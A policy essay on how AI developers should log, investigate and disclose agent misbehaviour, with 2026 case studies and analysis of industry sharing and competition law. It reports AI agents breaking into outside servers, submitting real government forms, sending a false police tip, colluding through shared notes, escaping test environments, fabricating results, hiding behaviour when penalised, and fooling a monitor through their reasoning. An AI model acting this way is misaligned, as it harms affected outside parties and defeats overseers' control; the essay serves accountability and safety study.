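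Each review takes two working days, so the 12 groups would take 24 days of work a month and the 90 groups would take 180, which is full-time work for about nine people. If the company has only two reviewers, they have 40 working days a month between them, enough for 20 reviews. If they chose 20 of the 90 groups at random, they would find on average about 0.9 of the four real weaknesses (4 × 20/90). At the higher threshold, they would have had time to review all 12 groups and would have found three. Lowering the threshold without hiring more reviewers would therefore make the company less safe.

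Reviewers would do better than chance if they began with the highest scores, but that amounts to raising the threshold again. A real company also wouldn't know how many serious weaknesses its log contained. It could estimate the number by fully reviewing a small random sample of the groups below the threshold each month. If reviewers keep finding real weaknesses in these samples, the threshold is too high.

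### What survives of Heinrich's ratio

Companies that study minor events to prevent major ones assume that the two share causes. The best-known source for this idea is Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 workplace accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the number of minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

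Later critics disputed both Heinrich's figures and his conclusion. Fred Manuele argued in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records are unavailable, and that many serious injuries come from unusual work or powerful sources of energy that play little part in everyday accidents. He also cited American insurance data showing that small claims had fallen much faster than large ones. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its American refineries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Preventing falls and cuts does little to stop workers from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid, as happened at Texas City.

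But the idea of shared causes is separate from the ratio and has better support. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested it on British railway reports in *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004), comparing the causes of near misses, of events that damaged property and of events that hurt or killed people. Only three of 21 types of cause occurred in significantly different proportions. The study covers only one industry, and reporters may describe causes in similar terms whatever the outcome, but it suggests that near misses can reveal something about accidents of the same general kind.

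The ratio of minor to major incidents can't be used to predict AI disasters. A company that has logged 300 minor events can't infer that a disaster is due, and a shorter log doesn't prove that the danger has fallen. Ezell and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. A developer that trains its models to avoid whatever appears in the log may therefore end up with fewer entries even though the models misbehave as often as before.

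The assumption that minor and serious events share causes should hold better for AI agents than for factory workers, at least among events that involve the same mechanism. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a tendency that appears in one is probably present in the others, and they often use the same internal services. Luck also has a large effect on the outcome. An agent that tries every password it finds may do nothing serious for weeks, until one password opens another company's server. The minor events and the serious one have the same cause and differ only in what the agent happened to find.

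Some serious events may have no minor precursors, though. A new model may be capable of an attack that its predecessors could not have attempted, and an agent that is hiding something has reason to avoid small violations that a monitor would catch. An incident log gives little warning of either, so it can't replace testing a new model before use. These cases are also the best reason to score the plausible worst case separately from the actual harm. Texas City shows the danger of managers counting frequent events and losing sight of the ones that could kill people.

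### Investigating the worst cases

A log can show that several events are related without showing why the agents behaved as they did. After the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed that AI companies log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

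METR had already found many incidents that a log could record. In May 2026, it published a report on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for the report. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped test environments or gained extra permissions, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

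METR wants investigators to first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. It also wants to know whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause of the behaviour, such as training runs that rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address that cause. Their answers would fill in the log's fields for the cause, the worst case and the check on the fix.

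Fully investigating an incident requires far more access than an outsider normally gets. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. In the most thorough inquiries, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. Because of these demands, full investigations are reserved for the worst cases. Companies should choose those cases by potential as well as actual harm, so that they also study serious failures that did little damage only by luck.

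NIST, NSA and CISA also want companies to work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics ask why AI companies rely so heavily on small non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established cybersecurity firms. The question is reasonable when an investigation involves tracing an intruder through servers. But a conventional security firm is less likely to know how to tell whether a training run taught a model to cheat, so a serious case may need both kinds of investigator.

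### Restarting work and notifying others

The agencies advise companies to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. Containment needs to be stronger than before because returning a system to its earlier condition also restores whatever allowed the incident to happen. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to make those decisions only after learning of the relevant risks.

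The second condition gives the log a practical use, because briefing an executive properly requires someone to collect the related entries, including those that other teams closed weeks ago. OpenAI's response leaders lacked that overview when the tests restarted on 7 July. Executives also have commercial reasons to restart quickly, so an entry should name whoever made the decision and include any objections from staff.

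The agencies list notification last, but they expect companies to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, so notification need not wait until the end. A log makes early notification easier because staff can look up which outside systems an agent touched before the full inquiry is finished. But the practices are voluntary, so a company can have this information, follow most of the practices carefully, and still notify the victim late or not at all. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

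### Who reads the log

A complete log can still fail if its readers have no power to act on it. Someone who can stop a project needs to review the escalated entries at fixed times, and someone else needs to check that the review took place. The volume of entries makes this hard. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, since there is too much data for people to read. AI systems will probably do much of the sorting and linking in incident logs as well, but NIST, NSA and CISA caution against relying on them alone. Regular human checks of entries that an AI system has dismissed would help, though they would add to reviewing time.

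An incident log can also help people who sue the company that keeps it. In American lawsuits, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers suing over its data breach a security firm's report on the incident. A log entry showing that staff noticed dangerous behaviour in May and let it continue could be very useful to a plaintiff after a breach in July.

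Candid entries in an incident log may become evidence against the company that keeps it. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers in charge of the response to a data breach often tell the technical investigators not to write a final report. If AI developers respond to the legal risk in the same way, their logs will be full of vague entries that nobody can link. But a careful log can also help a company prove that it acted responsibly, and a court may penalise a company that destroys records when it expects a lawsuit. A safe harbour could further reduce the legal risk of writing candid entries.

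## Incidents that companies disclosed late or by choice in 2026

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three similar break-ins by its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a small testing firm disclosed more incidents that autumn. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events, so the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

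### Slow detection and slow notification

In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting the incident had taken about two months. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, identifies at least three dates to compare in this case: when the event happened, when the developer discovered it, and when those affected were notified.

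Detection delay is the time from an event to its discovery, and notification delay is the time from discovery to notice. A legal duty to report can directly shorten only the notification delay, because no company can report an event it hasn't noticed. In Philadelphia, even a duty to give notice within a day would have helped very little, because the police would still have waited until late September for it.

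| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Gemini in three companies' systems | May | About late July | Unclear | About 18 September |
| Claude in outside systems during a security test | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
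| Claude's visa applications on a live government site | May and August | Unclear | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Claude's false tip to the police | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |
| Trajectory Labs' test agents on Epoch AI's website | October | October | By 13 November | 13 November |

Google's discovery date is inferred from Fischer and Presta's statement that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public. The developer's delays in noticing the event and in telling the people affected can both be estimated for the Medicare portal, the January security test and the police tip. In all three, the developer took longer to notice.

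### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI gave an internal agent an ordinary research question about how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The agent couldn't find the figures, and on 18 June it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents also accessed the websites of Victoria's health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare that month. OpenAI said the agents took no records about individual patients or crimes.

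OpenAI discovered all this only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after that date.

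OpenAI sent the email to the agency's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff check it once a day, and they opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a flaw, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident only nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September. The Australian government added some delay of its own, and a law that named a staffed contact point for such reports would probably have prevented much of that delay.

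The choice of inbox has some justification, because security researchers use such addresses to report software flaws and OpenAI's email concerned a "security vulnerability". But an American company's agent had broken into an Australian government server. The technical staff who read the inbox could fix the flaw, but ministers had to decide how to respond to OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, that same month, and Marles said Altman didn't mention the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based on press reports.

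OpenAI explained the delay on 28 September in a public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving each agency a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The Medicare case suggests that a short early notice would have been enough for the agency to act. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving a five-paragraph email. If OpenAI had sent a similar email in mid-August, the agency could have started repairs about a month earlier. During that delay, someone with worse intentions could have found the same flaw. Companies do have legitimate reasons to wait. OpenAI was searching billions of runs, and an agency that receives a half-understood warning may spend days on something trivial. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, whatever the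 agents downloaded appears to have been public already.

Even with the extra month, the notice doesn't seem to have been reliable. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reported after the apology that the agent had taken login credentials. If so, the email was wrong on an important point, because the agency would need to know which credentials to replace.

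A three-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the notice forward from 10 September to 15 August, 58 days after the break-in instead of 84. OpenAI took 55 of those 58 days to detect and document the incident.

Two of the other agencies waited even longer to hear from OpenAI, which told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. Outside researchers had independently found evidence of the institute's case and published it on 23 September. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the public records of a service that scans web addresses to show that agents tried to break into the institute's site in June.

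OpenAI's apology of 28 September was franker than its first statement about Hugging Face in July. The company named all four agencies and admitted that it should have warned them earlier. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October and said, "We also should have handled our response better." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) also mentions that OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth government site by then or soon afterwards, so the September apology had not covered everything.

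### Google's "mistaken identity"

In May, the security firm Irregular was testing Gemini's hacking abilities for Google. The model was meant to target only practice systems, but it reached the open web and entered three real companies' systems. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributed this to an apparent setup error and reported that Gemini seems not to have retrieved any information. Google disclosed the incident only when The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. Until then, Google had been one of the few leading developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

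Google said the episode was not an example of "model misalignment", meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports the company's account that Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped each time. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately".

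Even if that is right, it is a weak reason for silence. The three companies needed to check their systems for damage, whatever Gemini had inferred about them. Private notice could have met that need, but other developers also had a reason to hear about the test. Bot Mutiny cites press reports that Irregular was involved in similar incidents with models from Meta and OpenAI. An early public account of the set-up error might have led Irregular's other clients to check their own tests.

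Anthropic's experience is a good reason to distrust quick judgements about what a model believed. In July, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to think its real targets were part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded in September that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

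One of those models stopped after identifying its target as real, much as Gemini reportedly did. But it usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from different points in the same episode, so the original outcome may have been luck. Google may still be right about Gemini, which stopped in all three cases. But stopping is weaker evidence of good judgement than it first appears, and Google would need similar experiments to show how often Gemini stops.

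### Speed and accuracy at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed its July incidents quickly, and it later acknowledged that doing so had led to two problems: its explanation of Claude's behaviour was overconfident, and its search missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August, while gathering records for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

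This is some of the best evidence for OpenAI's original view that a company should finish investigating before disclosing an incident. But the July disclosure correctly reported the three break-ins, and its mistake about Claude's beliefs probably did the victims little harm. Anthropic corrected the mistake within six weeks and could have avoided it by leaving motives out of the first report. The missed transcripts are a reason to describe an early count as provisional, but not for withholding the incidents already found.

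Anthropic's September report also contains details that the company could easily have withheld. To let other researchers study the worst incident, in which a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, Anthropic released the full transcript. It admitted that its testing before release had not revealed behaviour this severe, and that one of its new types of monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other developers that use AI to monitor AI can test their own monitors for the same weakness. A short mandatory form about who was harmed and how would probably not have brought out any of these details.

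Anthropic also gave METR broader access than OpenAI had allowed. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

A month later, Anthropic disclosed some less serious events in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy wouldn't load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form, sending 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Officials processed none of them, and the department said its systems had not been compromised, according to Hoefer.

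Few laws would require a company to report 20 incomplete applications like those Anthropic explained in October. The episode is still useful to other developers because it shows how an agent's failed rehearsal can become a real submission. The dates also suggest a failure inside Anthropic, because either nobody had noticed the May applications by August or the company's response to them hadn't worked.

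Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency concerned and briefed the White House, which responded by demanding immediate disclosure of future incidents. Withholding the names was reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" hard for outsiders to check. In Philadelphia, where the name did come out, the police publicly criticised the delay. Readers of the report can't tell whether the other organisations had complaints.

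In September, Anthropic promised to set clear criteria for what it reports about its models' behaviour and when. Published criteria would make it easier to notice when the company departs from them, though it could still change them.

### Two accounts of the same test

In October, the testing company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, for answers that didn't exist. They probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events that month and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

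Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, within about six weeks of the first event. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get informed consent beforehand, actively monitor the agents during the test and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, considers these two accounts the most useful AI safety documents he read that month and notes that no regulator required either.

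Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. He compares this to the period before governments regulated shipping and electrical safety, when insurers paid for inspections of ships and tests of electrical devices. He expects later AI rules to build on voluntary reports in the same way. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence for this claim, and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

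His explanation fits this case well, because it is hard for either side to slant its account when the other publishes one too. If Trajectory had left out the return visits to the live site, Epoch could have reported them. But the historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because an insurer could cost a shipowner money by refusing to cover a ship that failed inspection, while Epoch could only embarrass Trajectory. The arrangement also depends on the affected party knowing what happened. Services Australia couldn't have published its own account in August because it didn't know about the break-in.

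### When outsiders forced the issue

In another incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in May and June. Nolan (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI then said its practices for disclosing such behaviour "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

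OpenAI was right that the industry had no standard, but that was true both before and after Reuters published its article, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI spoke only afterwards. OpenAI more likely spoke because staying silent no longer helped it. Google's disclosure followed the same course. If companies often wait for a journalist to call, the public will hear mostly about incidents that leave traces on public websites or that an employee is willing to leak. The public is much less likely to learn of a break-in at a small company that never notices it.

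One clear benefit of press pressure was that it made companies search their own records. Anthropic found its three July cases after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the Australian break-ins while reviewing old runs after the same breach. Without that publicity, both companies might have taken much longer to find these incidents. The Washington think tank CNAS warned in July that AI laboratories may lack the monitoring to notice when their models do real harm (CNAS, 2026).

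A duty to report would not necessarily have prompted the same searches. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that never looks has nothing to report, while searching 481 million transcripts creates a legal risk with every result. A notification deadline would not have shortened the roughly seven months that Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed. To counter the incentive not to search, a law could also require developers to monitor their agents, keep the records and search them after a known failure. Another option is to penalise companies for missing what a reasonable search would have found.

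## Sharing among developers through the Frontier Model Forum

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can warn its rivals without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs a private exchange for such warnings among six companies, and each member decides what to share.

### Six members and three kinds of information

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded FMF in 2023 as an industry-supported non-profit, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes them as vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards). Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate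 it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including acting autonomously and helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doesn't treat incidents as a separate category of information to share. A control incident could count as a flaw in a model's intended function or as a sign of worrying autonomy, but only if someone at the company saw it that way. The notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May 2026 might not have seemed to fit either description. FMF deliberately keeps the scope narrow so that information reaches the teams who can fix the problem without overwhelming them with trivial reports.

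Members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. FMF says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. FMF has not published the full agreement. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders therefore can't tell how FMF will enforce it, "if at all".

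Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that FMF's members include no startups or smaller companies, and that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI isn't a member. Hugging Face isn't a member either, although it might have had something to contribute. Its chief executive told Fortune that he was "not so surprised" by the collusion among OpenAI's agents, since his company hosts spaces where agents coordinate through a shared message board. *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies joined a separate security alliance led by Nvidia after the breach. FMF said in February 2026 that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

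### What the public knows about its use

FMF reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. It also reported using the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". These claims are plausible, but they come from the organisation that runs the exchange, and FMF did not say how many items members had shared or give an example of a flaw that a member had fixed as a result.

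Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports one specific use of FMF, in which the three companies share information to detect adversarial distillation. In adversarial distillation, a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of the companies' models without permission. Cooperation is easy here because the companies face a common opponent and none has to admit a mistake. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a member would tell the others that its own agents had escaped.

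There is little evidence about the exchange from the summer of 2026. FMF's page on it, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three public updates, the latest from two months before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the exchange, yet Anthropic searched its own test runs only after OpenAI's public announcement. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI told the other members about the agents' message board in late May, when one of its teams saw it. With that information, they could have started looking for similar behaviour almost two months sooner.

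### The case for a narrow duty to report

FMF published its main argument about reporting on 12 May 2026, before the breach. Its members have an interest in keeping the reporting duty narrow, since they would have to file many of the reports a broad law required, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguishes grave events from early signals. When an AI system has injured people or disrupted a power grid, the company usually knows that something serious has happened and the government may need to act, so a formal report to an authority is appropriate. Early signals are much harder to interpret, and most turn out to mean nothing. FMF would therefore limit mandatory reporting to precisely defined events tied to specific harms, and leave near misses and other precursors to voluntary channels.

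An engineer might notice that agents in a test are leaving each other notes and not know whether this matters. Through a voluntary exchange, she could ask someone at another company who might know that same afternoon. But if the law required companies to report any unauthorised coordination between agents, her question would become evidence that her company knew of a reportable event, and when it knew. The company's lawyers would want to see the message first, and might well advise her not to send it. FMF expects that companies in this position "will rationally limit what they share". A reporting requirement meant to produce more early warnings could therefore suppress warnings that companies already share voluntarily.

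A broad duty could also overwhelm the authority. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) described investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers in September. If officials spent two hours on each of 20,000 reports, the work would occupy about 23 people full time for a year. A government could afford that, but the officials might still miss the few reports that mattered. They also couldn't repair anyone's model. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the engineers at those companies most need to know about it.

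FMF is right that a threshold should be precise and that an agency needs the capacity to act on what it receives. The claim that broad duties discourage early warnings is harder to assess, since OpenAI and Google kept some incidents quiet for weeks in 2026 even though no broad federal duty deterred them from sharing. Lawmakers could also address the engineer's problem directly by specifying that a message sent through a recognised exchange doesn't start a reporting deadline. The risk to voluntary sharing would then be a weaker reason to exclude near misses from the duty.

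### Why a company may stay silent

A company that discloses an incident may face lawsuits, bad press and closer scrutiny, while most of the benefit goes to others who can now avoid the same failure.

In this invented example, six developers use similar test environments, and one discovers that its agents can escape. By disclosing this, it would lose 10 units: 4 from bad press, 3 from lawsuits, 2 from scrutiny by regulators and customers, and 1 from staff time. The other five would each gain 3 units by fixing their own environments, for a total of 15, so disclosure would leave the six developers 5 units better off overall. But the developer that found the problem stays silent because disclosure would leave it 10 units worse off.

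The company loses less by sharing an incident if it tells only the other five members and they keep it confidential. It then avoids the bad press and the scrutiny, and its loss falls to 4. Legal protection against lawsuits would reduce the loss by another 3, to 1. Sharing would still not be in the company's self-interest, but a little goodwill from the other members, or a persistent safety team, could now be enough to persuade it.

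Reciprocity gives members a selfish reason to disclose. If each of the six has one such incident a year and they all disclose, each loses 10 and saves 15 through the others' warnings, for a yearly gain of 5. A member that kept its own incident secret but still received the others' warnings would gain 15, so the others need some way to catch and exclude it. If they catch a silent member one time in four, each year of exclusion adds an expected loss of only 1.25 (a quarter of 5), so exclusion would have to last more than eight years to outweigh the 10 that the member saved.

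Reciprocity works far better when disclosures are confidential. Membership is then worth 11 a year (15 minus the 4 that disclosure costs), and silence saves only 4, so the threat of two years' exclusion is enough to deter it. A fine for silence can work even if the company gains nothing from membership. At the same one-in-four chance of detection, the fine must exceed 40 if disclosure costs 10, or 16 if it costs 4.

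| Arrangement | Cost of disclosure | Expected cost of silence | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | Stays silent |
| Legal protection | 7 | 0 | Stays silent |
| Confidentiality | 4 | 0 | Stays silent |
| Confidentiality and legal protection | 1 | 0 | Stays silent, unless it values goodwill at more than 1 |
| Reciprocity, with two years' exclusion | 10 | 2.5 | Stays silent |
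| Reciprocity and confidentiality, with two years' exclusion | 4 | 5.5 | Discloses |
| Fine of 50 | 10 | 12.5 | Discloses |

The example favours FMF's approach, since a confidential group can get its members to share information without any law. But this depends on the members having similar numbers of incidents, because the developer with the most incidents has the least reason to report them. A company with five a year would lose 20 by disclosing them in confidence and gain only 15 from the others' warnings. It would do better to leave, or to stay and report selectively.

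### Who can check a closed exchange

The chance of catching a member that doesn't share an incident may be lower than one in four, because nothing FMF has published suggests that members can inspect each other's incident logs. If members learn about unshared incidents mainly from the news, the private exchange depends on the publicity it was designed to avoid.

The exchange doesn't include affected parties. Suppose that the escaping agents in the example also entered an outside company's server, and that a prompt warning would save that company 8. Confidential sharing can give the other developers the full 15 while the company still loses 8. Hugging Face, Services Australia and the three companies that Gemini entered were all in that company's position. Even if FMF's members had shared everything with each other, none of these victims would have learned from it that they needed to replace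 a password.

Defenders of sharing only among members reply that companies would no longer be candid if the information were published. An engineer can describe an unfixed jailbreak to five counterparts who have promised to keep it secret, but if she published the description, attackers could use it. One suggestion in online discussion of the FMF is that a company's legal and communications staff would more readily approve sharing sensitive research with other laboratories than with the public. Confidential reporting in aviation relies on a similar idea.

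This is a good reason to keep the content of the messages secret, but not their number. FMF could publish how many warnings members exchanged each year, how many companies contributed and how many warnings led to a fix. An independent auditor could verify the figures without releasing any details. Outsiders would then have some way to tell whether the exchange is active or whether members mostly use it against common opponents.

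### Competition law

American competition law prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists sharing incidents and near misses among the forms of cooperation that could make AI safer. Its main example of a hard case is an agreement to pause development, because a pause limits what the companies produce.

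A court would probably allow developers to warn each other about a faulty test environment, because such a warning doesn't limit anyone's output. But lawyers also consider the cost of defending a case, and Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter companies from cooperation that would survive a legal challenge. The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security points out that the answer often takes months.

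Legal uncertainty appears to have made FMF members cautious about sharing information. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that a company had voluntarily given to the government.

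Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies stated that competition law should not block companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Their statement couldn't protect companies from private lawsuits, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption from competition law. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would extend similar protection to sharing information about specified AI security risks, including substantial losses of the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers belong to an institute that advised the bill's sponsors.

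The bill also covers agreements to delay models, which are much more controversial. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow development. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that some industries had used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

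None of these objections is a strong reason against telling a rival how an agent escaped. Incident sharing would probably have a better chance in a separate bill. Companies may also already have more freedom to share than they admit. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Competition law also can't explain a company's failure to warn the owner of a hacked server, since that warning involves no agreement with a competitor.

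### Trade secrets

A detailed incident report may reveal how a company trains its models, what tools its agents use and what an unreleased model can do. Rivals would value this information, and their engineers can't forget it once they have read it. FMF's limits on use help, but a company would find it hard to prove that a competitor had used a safety report to improve a product. Receiving a report is also risky, because the sender may accuse the recipient of theft if the recipient later develops a similar method on its own.

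Members can avoid part of the problem by sharing a test instead of an explanation. A collection of jailbreaks lets each company try the same attacks on its own model without learning how the others built theirs. The same could work for some control incidents, if a developer shared a copy of the task and the test environment in which its agents misbehaved. A company whose model failed would know it had the weakness but would still have to find the cause itself. The sender's training records might contain the answer, but it would be very reluctant to show them to a competitor.

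## Confidential reporting in aviation, railways and hospitals

American aviation has a compulsory reporting system for accidents and a voluntary one for mistakes and near misses. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The same duty covers certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates crashes but can't regulate or fine anyone.

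The voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports of less serious events. According to Wei and Heim, it is the voluntary system from another industry that people most often recommend as a model for AI. American railways copied it, but few companies joined.

### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

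The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for such a system and asked NASA to run it. NASA could not punish pilots, so pilots had less reason to fear reporting their mistakes to it. ASRS began work in April 1976.

### From a pilot's form to an alert

Suppose a pilot climbs above the altitude a controller assigned. She sends NASA a form with her name, her contact details and an account of what happened. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries her name, stamped with the date, as proof that she reported. An analyst with aviation experience then reads the account, calls her if something is unclear, and removes any detail that could identify her.

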